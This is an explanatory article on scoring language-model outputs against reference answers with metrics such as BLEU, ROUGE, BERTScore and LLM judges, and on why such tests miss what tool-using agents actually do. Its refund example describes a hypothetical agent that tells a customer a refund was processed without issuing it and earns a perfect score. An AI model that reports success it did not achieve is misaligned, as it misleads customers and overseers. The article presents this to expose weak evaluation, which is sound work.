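# Single-turn scoring of language model output against reference answers, and its limits for tool-using agents

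## How a single-turn reference test works, and what an agent does differently

Single-turn evaluation is the most common automatic way to test a language model. The tester gives the model one prompt, takes one output, and scores only that output. The score usually comes from comparing the output with a reference answer that someone chose in advance as correct or good, such as the right letter in a multiple-choice exam, a professional translation, or an editor's summary. The results tables released with new models mostly report averages over thousands of these comparisons.

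Single-turn reference tests were developed for tasks that produce only text. Comparing one output with one reference answer is a valid test only if four conditions hold. The prompt must contain everything the model needs, and it must not depend on what the model did earlier. Comparison with the reference must be able to identify a good answer. The model's work must also have no effect beyond its output. Translating a sentence nearly meets all four conditions. Many models now work as agents, however, calling tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding what to do next. By the time an agent stops, it may have changed files, bookings or bank balances as well as written a message. An agent can violate any of the four conditions, sometimes several in one run.

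### The parts of the test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, reduces single-turn evaluation to "a prompt, a response, and grading logic". A test against references adds the reference answer, and an average over many items turns the separate scores into a result for the model. If M is the model, x the prompt of an item, y its reference answer and m the scoring rule, the result over N items is

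$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\big(M(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The rule m is a reference-based metric that turns an output and a reference answer into a number. Each term in the sum depends on only one item, so a tester can run the items in any order, or at the same time on different machines, and can rerun a single item when its score looks odd.

In practice, a software framework runs the test. One of the best known is HELM, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). Each HELM item consists of an input string and a list of reference strings, each marked correct or incorrect. For example, one item from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and only homeostasis is marked correct. HELM then builds the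 prompt, a step the paper calls adaptation. In the paper's runs, this meant placing five solved examples before the new question. The framework sends the prompt to the model with a few settings. A temperature of 0 makes the model pick its most probable token (a word or a piece of one) every time, and a limit of one token keeps the answer short. The model returns a completion, here a single letter. The metric compares it with the letter for homeostasis and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

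A tester specifies a run in HELM by naming a scenario (a use case with its list of items), an adaptation method and a metric. The rest is automatic, which makes large-scale testing possible. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, using 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. They paid $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) uses HELM Lite, a smaller suite with ten scenarios, including MMLU, mathematics problems and translation.

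The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library, has a similar design. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop it, describe each task as a data source, a template for the prompt, a type of request to the model, and rules for cleaning up the output and computing the metric. There are three types of request. The library can ask the model to generate text until it reaches a stopping point. It can measure how well the model predicts a whole document. Or it can ask how probable the model finds a given string y of k tokens after the prompt x:

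$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Many multiple-choice tests use this last request. The library computes the sum for every answer option and counts the option with the highest sum as the model's choice, so the model never writes anything. Each extra token adds another negative number, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Testers often correct for this by dividing the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes.

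Choices like these can change a model's score substantially. Biderman and colleagues ran the same models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, with two common prompt styles, one that lists the options with letters and one that leaves the list out. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, scored 81.3% with the list and 56.7% without it. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did better without the list, scoring 38.0% compared with 26.6%. The averaging method also affects the score. MMLU's official script averages over questions, while averaging over the 57 subjects, which differ in size, changes results by several percentage points.

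The number of items also limits what a score can show. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164. If a model solves 80% of them, its score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model that scores 83% may be no better. The LM Evaluation Harness estimates this error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of items from the original set, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average changes. Biderman and colleagues explain that this estimate covers how much the score might change with other questions of the same sort. Repeated runs are needed to measure how much it might change if the same model answered the same questions again.

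### From exact match to an LLM judge

The hard part of the formula is m, because people can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Each of the usual metrics is an imperfect way around it.

The crudest compromise is to restrict the answers so that comparing strings is enough to score them. Exact match, usually after some tidying of the text, gives 1 if the output and reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading questions on Wikipedia articles, ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and accepts a match with any of several reference answers. When the answer is a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, the average of these scores is accuracy, the share of items the model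 got right.

Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are toxic. A model that labels every comment harmless reaches 98% accuracy and finds nothing. Testers therefore also compute precision P, the share of the comments labelled toxic that really are, and recall R, the share of the toxic comments that the model labelled as such, and combine the two in their harmonic mean:

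$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The model that calls everything harmless has a recall of 0, and testers set its F1 at 0.

*SQuAD* applies the same formula to words. It treats the output and the reference as bags of tokens, ignoring their order. Precision is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the output. If there are several references, it takes the highest F1. Unlike exact match, F1 gives partial credit. In one of its examples, the output is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", so exact match gives 0. After "the" is removed, the answers have two and four tokens and share two, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. When one person's answers were scored against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, and most mismatches were harmless differences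 like this one.

Longer texts need something that also registers word order. The classic tool is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced the n-gram metric BLEU for machine translation, where human grading was too slow and expensive for day-to-day development. BLEU starts from precision: of the n-grams in the output, what share also occurs in a reference? Taken literally, that question invites cheating. An output that consists of the word "refund" seven times would have a precision of 7/7 against any reference that contains the word. BLEU clips the count, so that a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, and the cheat drops to 1/7. The full formula is

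$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here the p's are the clipped precisions and the w's are their weights. Usually n runs from 1 to 4 and every weight is 1/4, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output's length c is less than the reference length r. Without it, a system could translate one easy phrase, leave out the rest and still have perfect precision. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), a second paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, explains that BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set before dividing. It is more a score for a system than for a sentence, although people do use it on single sentences. *TensorBLEU* (2025)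 is a recent implementation for scoring single sentences during training.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summarisation, turns the question round: what share of the reference's n-grams did the output reproduce? That is recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 pairs. ROUGE-L counts the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Later practice often adds precision and reports F1. If output and reference have c and r words and share k of them, precision is k/c, recall is k/r, and the formula for F1 simplifies to

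$$\text{ROUGE-1 } F_1 = \frac{2k}{c + r}$$

These counts depend on how the test is set up. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, calls BLEU a family of methods with parameters that papers often leave out. He scored one system's translations using four ways of splitting text into tokens. Excluding the one that masks rare words, the scores for one language pair differed by as much as 1.8 points, more than many papers report as progress. The number of references also affects the score. One English–Finnish system scored 22.04 against a single reference and 25.25 against two.

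N-gram metrics can also score a sentence with a different meaning above a paraphrase, because they count matching words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, above "consumers prefer imported cars", which means nearly the same as the reference but shares only one.

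Their remedy replaces identical words with similar ones. A neural network such as BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the sentence around it. Tokens with related uses get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity. BERTScore pairs every token with its closest counterpart in the other sentence and averages the cosines. Let the reference have r tokens with vectors u and the output c tokens with vectors v, all scaled to length 1 so that the dot product of two vectors gives their cosine. Then

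$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{1 \le j \le c} u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\max_{1 \le i \le r} u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are again precision and recall, but they use degrees of similarity, where ROUGE counts only exact matches. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated sentences score well above 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version that sets zero at the average score of a million random sentence pairs.

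The newest rule uses another language model to make the comparison. An LLM judge receives a prompt with the question, the output, usually a list of criteria and often the reference answer, and replies with a grade. In the simplest version, m is 1 if the judge replies "correct" and 0 if it replies "incorrect". *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the line from BLEU and ROUGE through BERTScore to LLM judges, which spread after MT-Bench, a 2023 dialogue test graded by the model GPT-4. Anthropic's guide describes LLM judges as flexible and able to capture nuance, but notes that they cost more than code, can give different grades to the same text, and need checking against human graders. They also have the circularity problem that Biderman and colleagues describe, since one model is grading another. A reference answer reduces this problem somewhat,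 because the judge then has to compare two texts and need not know the answer itself.

The older scoring rules are still in use. Nine of the fourteen benchmarks in Ni and colleagues' table on core language ability report some form of accuracy.

### What happens inside an agent's run

Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, describe a plain language model as confined to "single-turn, text-to-text interactions". What lifts that restriction is ordinary software around the model, the harness. It passes tool results to the model, carries out the model's calls and decides when the run ends. (Anthropic's guide says "agent harness", to distinguish it from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs tests. The name of the LM Evaluation Harness has the second meaning.) For one request from a user, the loop goes as follows:

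1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's message and a record of everything so far.
2. The model produces either a message or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as "issue_refund" with a charge number and an amount.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function and collects the result, which may be data, a confirmation or an error.
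4. The harness adds the call and its result to the record and goes back to the beginning.
5. If it is a message to the user, the harness delivers it and waits for a reply or ends the run. It can also cut the run short at a limit on time, cost or the number of calls.

A step is one decision by the model, either a message or a tool call. The environment is the files, databases, websites or accounts that the tool calls read and change. The trajectory, also called the transcript or trace, is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's guide uses a flight booking to distinguish the outcome from what the agent reports. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

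In symbols, let h be the record, a the model's step, o the tool's result, s the state of the environment and E the rules by which the environment responds. Then for every tool call

$$a_t = M(h_t), \qquad (o_t,\, s_{t+1}) = E(s_t,\, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

In a single-turn test, the tester writes every prompt x before the model produces any output. In an agent test, the tester writes the opening record and sets up the environment, and each later prompt contains the model's own earlier steps and whatever the environment returned. The single-turn test is the special case in which the loop runs once and E is not used.

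Yehudai and colleagues divide a tool call into five steps: recognising that the request needs a function, choosing the function, filling in its arguments, executing it, and working the result into a reply. Only the reply reaches the user as text. A metric that compares the reply with a reference does not directly measure the first four steps, though errors in them may show up in the reply.

The words "turn" and "step" are easily confused. A turn is one exchange between user and model, and a step is one output from the model. A programmer might send an agent one message asking it to fix a failing login page. The agent may then search the code, open six files, change two, run the tests, read the error, change one of the files again and rerun the tests before it reports back. That is more than a dozen steps in one turn, and a larger job can take many times more. A chat of ten exchanges without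 tools, by contrast, has ten turns of one step each. A task can therefore take a single turn for the user and still be very different from a single-turn evaluation, which allows the model only one output.

Sources differ in how they use "turn" and "step". Anthropic's guide describes agents that use tools "across many turns", where most of those turns are steps in the sense above. Yehudai and colleagues distinguish the terms in describing how the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, added both multi-turn and multi-step tasks.

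### Two agents and one refund

Suppose a shop charges a customer twice for the same order, and the customer asks the support agent to refund the extra $49.99. The tester's reference answer is "Your refund of $49.99 has been processed".

Agent A writes exactly that sentence and calls no tool, so no money moves. Agent B takes three steps in a single turn. It looks up the charges, issues the refund and, after receiving a confirmation, writes "I have sent $49.99 back to your card".

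Now score the two replies with ROUGE-1 F1, ignoring case and counting "$49.99" as one word. The reference has seven words: your, refund, of, $49.99, has, been, processed. Agent A's reply has the same seven, so precision and recall are both 7/7 and the F1 is 1.0. Agent B's reply has eight: i, have, sent, $49.99, back, to, your, card. Two of them, "$49.99" and "your", occur in the reference. Precision is 2/8 and recall is 2/7, which gives

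$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{8} \times \frac{2}{7}}{\frac{2}{8} + \frac{2}{7}} = \frac{2 \times 2}{8 + 7} = \frac{4}{15} \approx 0.27$$

The agent that did the job scores about a quarter as high as the agent that did nothing. Agent B's score is also a little arbitrary because it depends on the tokeniser, as Post's findings would suggest. If the tokeniser splits "$49.99" into a currency sign and a number, the texts have eight and nine tokens and share three, so the F1 rises to 6/17, about 0.35.

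BLEU is harsher. Agent B's reply shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference, so its precision for pairs is 0. BLEU multiplies the precisions together, so the whole score is also 0 unless the tester smooths the counts.

A third agent might try to issue the refund, get an error from the payment system and truthfully reply, "Your refund of $49.99 has not been processed". Seven of the reply's eight words are in the reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 14/15, or 0.93. Its BLEU precisions for runs of one to four words are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and their product is 1/8. There is no brevity penalty because the reply is longer than the reference, so the BLEU score is the fourth root of 1/8, or 0.59. The word "not" reverses the meaning of the reference, but this reply still scores far above Agent B's on both metrics.

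| | Agent A | Agent B | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has the money back | no | yes | no |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| BLEU, no smoothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Crude metrics cause some of the problems in the table, and better ones would help. BERTScore should give Agent B some credit for the similarity between "sent back" and "refund". An LLM judge given the reference would probably accept Agent B's reply as equivalent and reject the report of failure.

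Agent A's reply matches the reference answer word for word, so any sensible metric gives it full marks. Changing m can't lower that score as long as y stays the same and m receives only the reply. Even an ideal judge of meaning would score the two agents equally. The difference between them is an entry in the shop's payment records, which the tester can find only by checking the tool calls or the records themselves.

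## Why sentiment analysis and summarisation suit this kind of test

A user who asks for a sentiment label or a summary wants only the text, unlike one who asks for a refund. Both tasks also meet most of the other conditions for a valid single-turn test. Sentiment analysis meets them more fully than summarisation, because comparison with a reference answer is a more reliable way to judge a label than a summary.

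### The four conditions

A prompt is complete if it contains everything a competent person would need to do the task well. A prompt to translate "You are late" into French is incomplete, because French uses one word for "you" with a friend and another with a stranger or a group. A model that guesses the wrong word loses points through bad luck. Asking whom the speaker is addressing would be sensible, but the question would score close to zero because the reference answer is a translation.

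Fixed input means that nothing in the prompt depends on what the model did earlier, so every model gets the same prompts. Without fixed input, an early mistake changes the later prompts, and two models that began with the same task may soon be answering different questions. A difference in their scores could then come from the models or from the questions.

Comparison with the reference must also be able to recognise a good answer. With a scoring rule m and a reference y, this means that for every good output a and every bad output b to the same prompt,

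$$m(a, y) > m(b, y)$$

When this fails, the score measures resemblance to one person's wording. That is how the message reporting a failed refund could score higher than the message from the agent that had issued the refund.

Finally, the model's work must have no effect beyond its output. Otherwise, two runs with the same output get the same score even if only one of them sent the customer money.

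A tester can usually tell from reading the task whether the input is complete and fixed, and whether the task has outside effects. Finding out whether good answers score well against a reference takes an experiment, in which people judge a set of outputs and the tester checks whether the scores match their judgements. Most of the evidence on sentiment analysis and summarisation comes from experiments like this.

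### Sentiment analysis: one expected label

In sentiment analysis, a model reads a text such as a film review and labels the writer's attitude, usually as positive or negative, sometimes as neutral. It is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a test suite from 2018. According to Ni and colleagues, GLUE made it the norm to test models on many tasks at once. The prompt contains the review, one label does not affect the next review, and labelling changes nothing in the world.

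In sentiment analysis, the model chooses from a closed set of labels, so paraphrase is not a problem, and exact match is as good as any other metric if the reference label is correct.

A few per cent of the sentiment labels are doubtful. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test half of IMDB, 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. An algorithm flagged 1,310 labels as suspicious, and five crowd workers checked each one. Fewer than three of the five agreed with the existing label in 725 cases, or 2.9% of the test set. For Amazon product reviews, the estimate from a sample was 3.9%. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

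Only some of these are plain mistakes. Most workers chose the opposite label for 173 of the 725 IMDB reviews, and the other 552 had no majority for any answer. The instructions caused some of this disagreement. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes a second check of the flagged reviews, with a clearer question about the overall sentiment and the added options "neutral" and "off-topic". Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on IMDB and from 0.01 to 0.56 on Amazon.

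These errors limit what the test can measure. A model that read every IMDB review correctly would still be marked wrong on the 173 items with wrong labels, and would score between 97.1% and 99.3%, depending on how it labelled the 552 disputed ones. The sampling error with 25,000 reviews is only about 0.1 points. The test can easily separate a model at 85% from one at 92%, but it is of little use for ranking models above 97%. Errors at this level need not change which model scores highest, though. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in two image test sets, the models kept their ranking.

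Short, informal texts cause more disagreement than film reviews. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which 83 native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets went through labelling twice. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

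$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The version used for tweets treats a disagreement between negative and positive as worse than one between negative and neutral. Alpha between different people was 0.61 for English, 0.57 for Polish and 0.49 for Slovenian. People also labelled some tweets differently when they saw them again. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets, and their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.59 and 0.76.

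Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators is an approximate ceiling on a classifier's measured performance. If the agreement between two careful annotators is only 0.57, a program that labels tweets as well as a third careful annotator should score about 0.57 against either of them. The Polish classifier levelled off at 0.54 after 150,000 training tweets. The Bulgarian classifier slightly exceeded the ceiling, scoring 0.38 where agreement between annotators was 0.37.

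Sarcasm is one reason for the disagreement, because it can reverse the sentiment of a sentence without changing a word. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a set of Yoruba texts, three annotators with the same guidelines marked 31%, 41% and 46% of the items as sarcastic. Each annotator was consistent, but they needed different amounts of evidence to call a text sarcastic. A model's score therefore depends on whose threshold went into the reference labels. The input can also lack information that helps people recognise sarcasm. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), the 2024 model GPT-4o reached an F1 of 67%, averaged over the sarcastic and non-sarcastic classes, on spoken lines. The model worked from text, while a listener would also have heard the speaker's tone of voice.

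Mixed reviews are just as hard. One review in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) praises hotel bar food in California for its "fresh avocados, old chicken, and reasonably recent greens". On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), four annotators gave it 2, 2, 0 and −1. The most common label is "very positive" and the average is 0.75. If the tester uses the most common label as the reference, a model that gives a lower rating because of the joke about the chicken gets no credit.

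Sentiment is easier to agree on than most judgements about tone. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark on what speakers mean beyond their literal words, puts typical agreement on sentiment above 0.70 (kappa), compared with 0.46 (alpha) for a well-known dataset with 27 emotion labels. In 94 of its own scenarios, all three annotators picked different emotions, but in 38 of those they agreed on whether the emotion was positive, negative or neutral. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) traces such disagreement to overlapping categories and to differences in how broadly annotators apply labels and where they draw the boundaries. Annotators have fewer opportunities to disagree in these ways when there are only two or three coarse labels.

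Doubtful labels matter more with recent models, because many of the remaining mismatches are on texts that people also disagree about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from political science, with 100 texts in each. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that had divided the students. These tasks have the same form as sentiment analysis, though they were not about sentiment as such. A mismatch with the reference can mean that the model is wrong, that the label is wrong, or that the text has two reasonable readings, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

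Testers can handle disagreement over labels fairly cheaply. They can write clearer instructions, collect several labels per text, and then either drop the disputed texts or keep the full spread of labels as the reference. This takes a few more annotators per item. The test is well suited to ordinary reviews with two or three possible labels.

### Summarisation: many good answers

A summarisation prompt contains the whole source text, and the summary is the only output. The input is fixed, and nothing else changes. The prompt also gives the model nearly everything it needs, although one that only asks for "a summary" leaves out who the reader is and what they want to know.

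The main difficulty is that good summaries differ. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three datasets with several human-written summaries per document and scored each summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L score was between 25 and 29 out of 100. For the same news article, ROUGE-1 scores could vary by about 35 points on average depending on who wrote the summary. The summarisation systems' scores typically spanned less than 20 points.

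Low scores would do no harm if better summaries still scored higher than worse ones. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested this with 16 summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019 and 100 news articles. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether it picked out the important content). Each metric compared the summaries with 11 references per article. The study then compared the metric's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

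$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means that the metric's ranking is identical to the experts'. At 0, the metric matches the experts' order on half the pairs, as expected by chance, and at 0.25 it matches on five pairs in eight.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
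| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-1 is somewhat informative, especially about consistency, but length alone predicts consistency better than ROUGE-L, BLEU or BERTScore does. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that word overlap tracked consistency because most of these systems copied heavily from the article, and copied sentences are rarely false.

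The references were also worse than many of the outputs. They came from bullet points on news sites and sometimes included links or teasers for other stories. The experts gave the references 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.18 for the BART model's summaries and 4.16 for the article's first three sentences. If an output is better than its reference, changing it to match the reference more closely makes it worse.

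Human ratings have weaknesses too. The experts' agreement was only 0.41 in the first round and rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and reconsider large differences. Five crowd workers also rated every summary, and their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

General-purpose language models widened the gap between metric scores and human judgements. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO and T0, two models trained on summarisation datasets. They collected 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all too new for any of the models to have seen in training. Three people per article chose the best and worst summaries. By majority vote, GPT-3 had the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 30% for the runners-up.

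The metrics gave the opposite result. On 500 older CNN articles with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4. On older BBC articles, the scores were 20.6 and 41.0. Researchers had regarded differences of five points or more as a fairly safe sign of human preference. The ratings and the scores come from different articles, which weakens the comparison a little, but T0's results also suggest that ROUGE favoured models that had learned the style of the references. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE for the three datasets included in its training and lost on the fourth, which was not included.

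Even so, people did not agree on one best summary. The three annotators unanimously chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. A single reference reflects one writer's taste, so even a perfect comparison with it would miss what other readers prefer.

Newer studies find much the same. Casola and colleagues had three students rate summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, of 48 documents in 12 genres. For individual summaries, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings. One reason may be that the ratings hardly differed, which left the metrics little to detect. The four models' average ratings for coherence, for example, all lay between 4.42 and 4.75. ROUGE nevertheless appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed.

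A metric that works on one kind of text may not work on another. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets. BLEU had a tau of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers, so it tended to score less accurate summaries higher. BERTScore had a tau of −0.46 on government reports. Each of these two datasets has only 17 documents, and the results are sensitive to the set-up. ROUGE-L reached 0.55 on the SummEval data, far above any value that Fabbri and colleagues found for it.

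### Three repairs and their costs

The oldest fix is to collect several references, so that an output can match any of them. Casola and colleagues drew different references at random 100 times and checked whether the ranking of the systems stayed the same. On the SummEval data, ROUGE with the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. People have to write every reference, and most datasets have only one per document. The benefit also seems smaller for newer systems, since extra references improved the correlation with human ratings for the systems of 2017 to 2019 but had no effect or slightly lowered it for the four language models.

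Factual-consistency checks compare the summary with its source. SummaC, for example, uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. This catches errors that barely affect word overlap. Nguyen and colleagues describe a patent summary in which a model turned the abbreviation "RIBS" into "bribs coordination". The mistake ruins the technical meaning, but it would change only a word or two of the overlap that ROUGE measures.

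SummaC reached a tau of 0.65 on the SummEval news articles and 0.70 on scientific papers, but close to zero on patents. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-3's summaries scored low for accuracy on several earlier checks, even though the researchers rarely saw a factual error when they read them. Consistency is also only one part of quality, since a summary that repeats one true sentence and omits everything else is still consistent. A tester therefore needs a second measure for coverage, and evidence that the check works on the kind of document being summarised.

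LLM judges can assess several qualities at once, but how closely their scores match human ratings varies. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compares metrics with human ratings of how well 126 summaries covered the main arguments. An LLM judge's scores correlated with the ratings at up to 0.80, while the best similarity metric reached 0.40. For summaries of computer code, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports correlations for LLM judges that barely reached 0.30 and were sometimes negative. Conventional metrics did better but stayed below 0.50. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of many such comparisons, cites evidence that LLM judges match human ratings better than older metrics do, but that their correlations are low to moderate and vary widely between methods.

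Judges have biases of their own. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that a judge's agreement with human ratings on the SummEval summaries depends on whether a five-point scale runs from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, or 2 to 6, even though a person would treat these as the same scale.

Model judges can also be too generous. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models grade single answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. Every judge accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Skill at answering a question was only weakly related to skill at grading other answers to it, so choosing a judge that is good at the task was of limited help. The relationship became much stronger when each judge first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference. Writing that answer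 takes more computation, and a judge that gets the question wrong then grades against a wrong reference. The judges were models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0, so current ones may be more accurate, but a tester still has to check them against human grades for each new task.

About two thirds of the LLM judges in the papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed worked without a reference. Such a test is still single-turn, but the judge checks the summary against the source or a list of criteria. Summarisation therefore suits reference scoring only partly. The prompt and the output contain nearly everything that matters, but resemblance to a reference gives at best a rough ranking of older systems and does little to distinguish between good modern summaries.

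### An early warning from dialogue

The problem can be much worse in open-ended conversation. Around 2015, researchers began to score chatbots with BLEU and ROUGE, comparing each reply with what a person had said at the same point in a recorded conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these scores agreed with human ratings. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five possible replies to each. Some replies came from people, some from programs, and one in five was a random line from another conversation. Volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 5.

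Comparison with the reference did not reliably identify good replies, even though the replies ranged from sensible to absurd and should have been easy to tell apart. On Twitter, BLEU-4 had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, and ROUGE had 0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few replies. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric had a significant correlation. The volunteers' ratings were consistent. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

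Large samples can hide this failure because they shrink the margin of error, which shows how repeatable a score is but not whether it measures quality. Metrics based on word embeddings separated older from newer chatbots with margins of error of only a few thousandths, but the same metrics had correlations of about 0.2 with human ratings on Twitter and none on Ubuntu.

One of their examples shows why dialogue is harder than summarisation. When a speaker suggests seeing a film, the recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a chatbot's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are reasonable, but the chatbot's reply has a BLEU score of 0. Because the replies have opposite meanings, BERTScore or an LLM judge checking for equivalence with the reference could reasonably reject the chatbot's reply too. Two good summaries of an article share much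 of their content because they have the same source, whereas a speaker in a conversation can accept, refuse or change the subject.

A better judge would therefore have to assess the reply against the conversation instead of the reference. Liu and colleagues proposed metrics that do this, but warned that learning to recognise a good reply might be as hard as learning to write one. Their experiment also avoided the difficulty of a chatbot having to continue from its own earlier reply, because every context came from a recorded conversation.

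## Fixed input: scoring a step from a correct history or from the agent's own

Testers often score agents from recordings too, as in the dialogue experiment. They take a record of one good run, made by a person or a strong model, and cut it into steps. At each step, the model under test receives the record up to that point and produces the next message or tool call. The tester compares the model's step with the recorded one, then discards the model's step. At the next step, the model again receives an error-free record, whatever it did before.

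Correct-history scoring turns a long run into ordinary single-turn items by scoring each step from a correct history, without anyone having to build a working shop or website for the agent to act in. Papers also call it gold-history, next-turn or offline evaluation. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still a dominant method in practice because it is cheap and reproducible.

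Let h* be the reference record before a step and a* the recorded step. The score over T steps is then

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m\big(M(h^*_t),\, a^*_t\big)$$

In a closed-loop run, the model continues from its own steps, and the tester scores the outcome or the whole trajectory.

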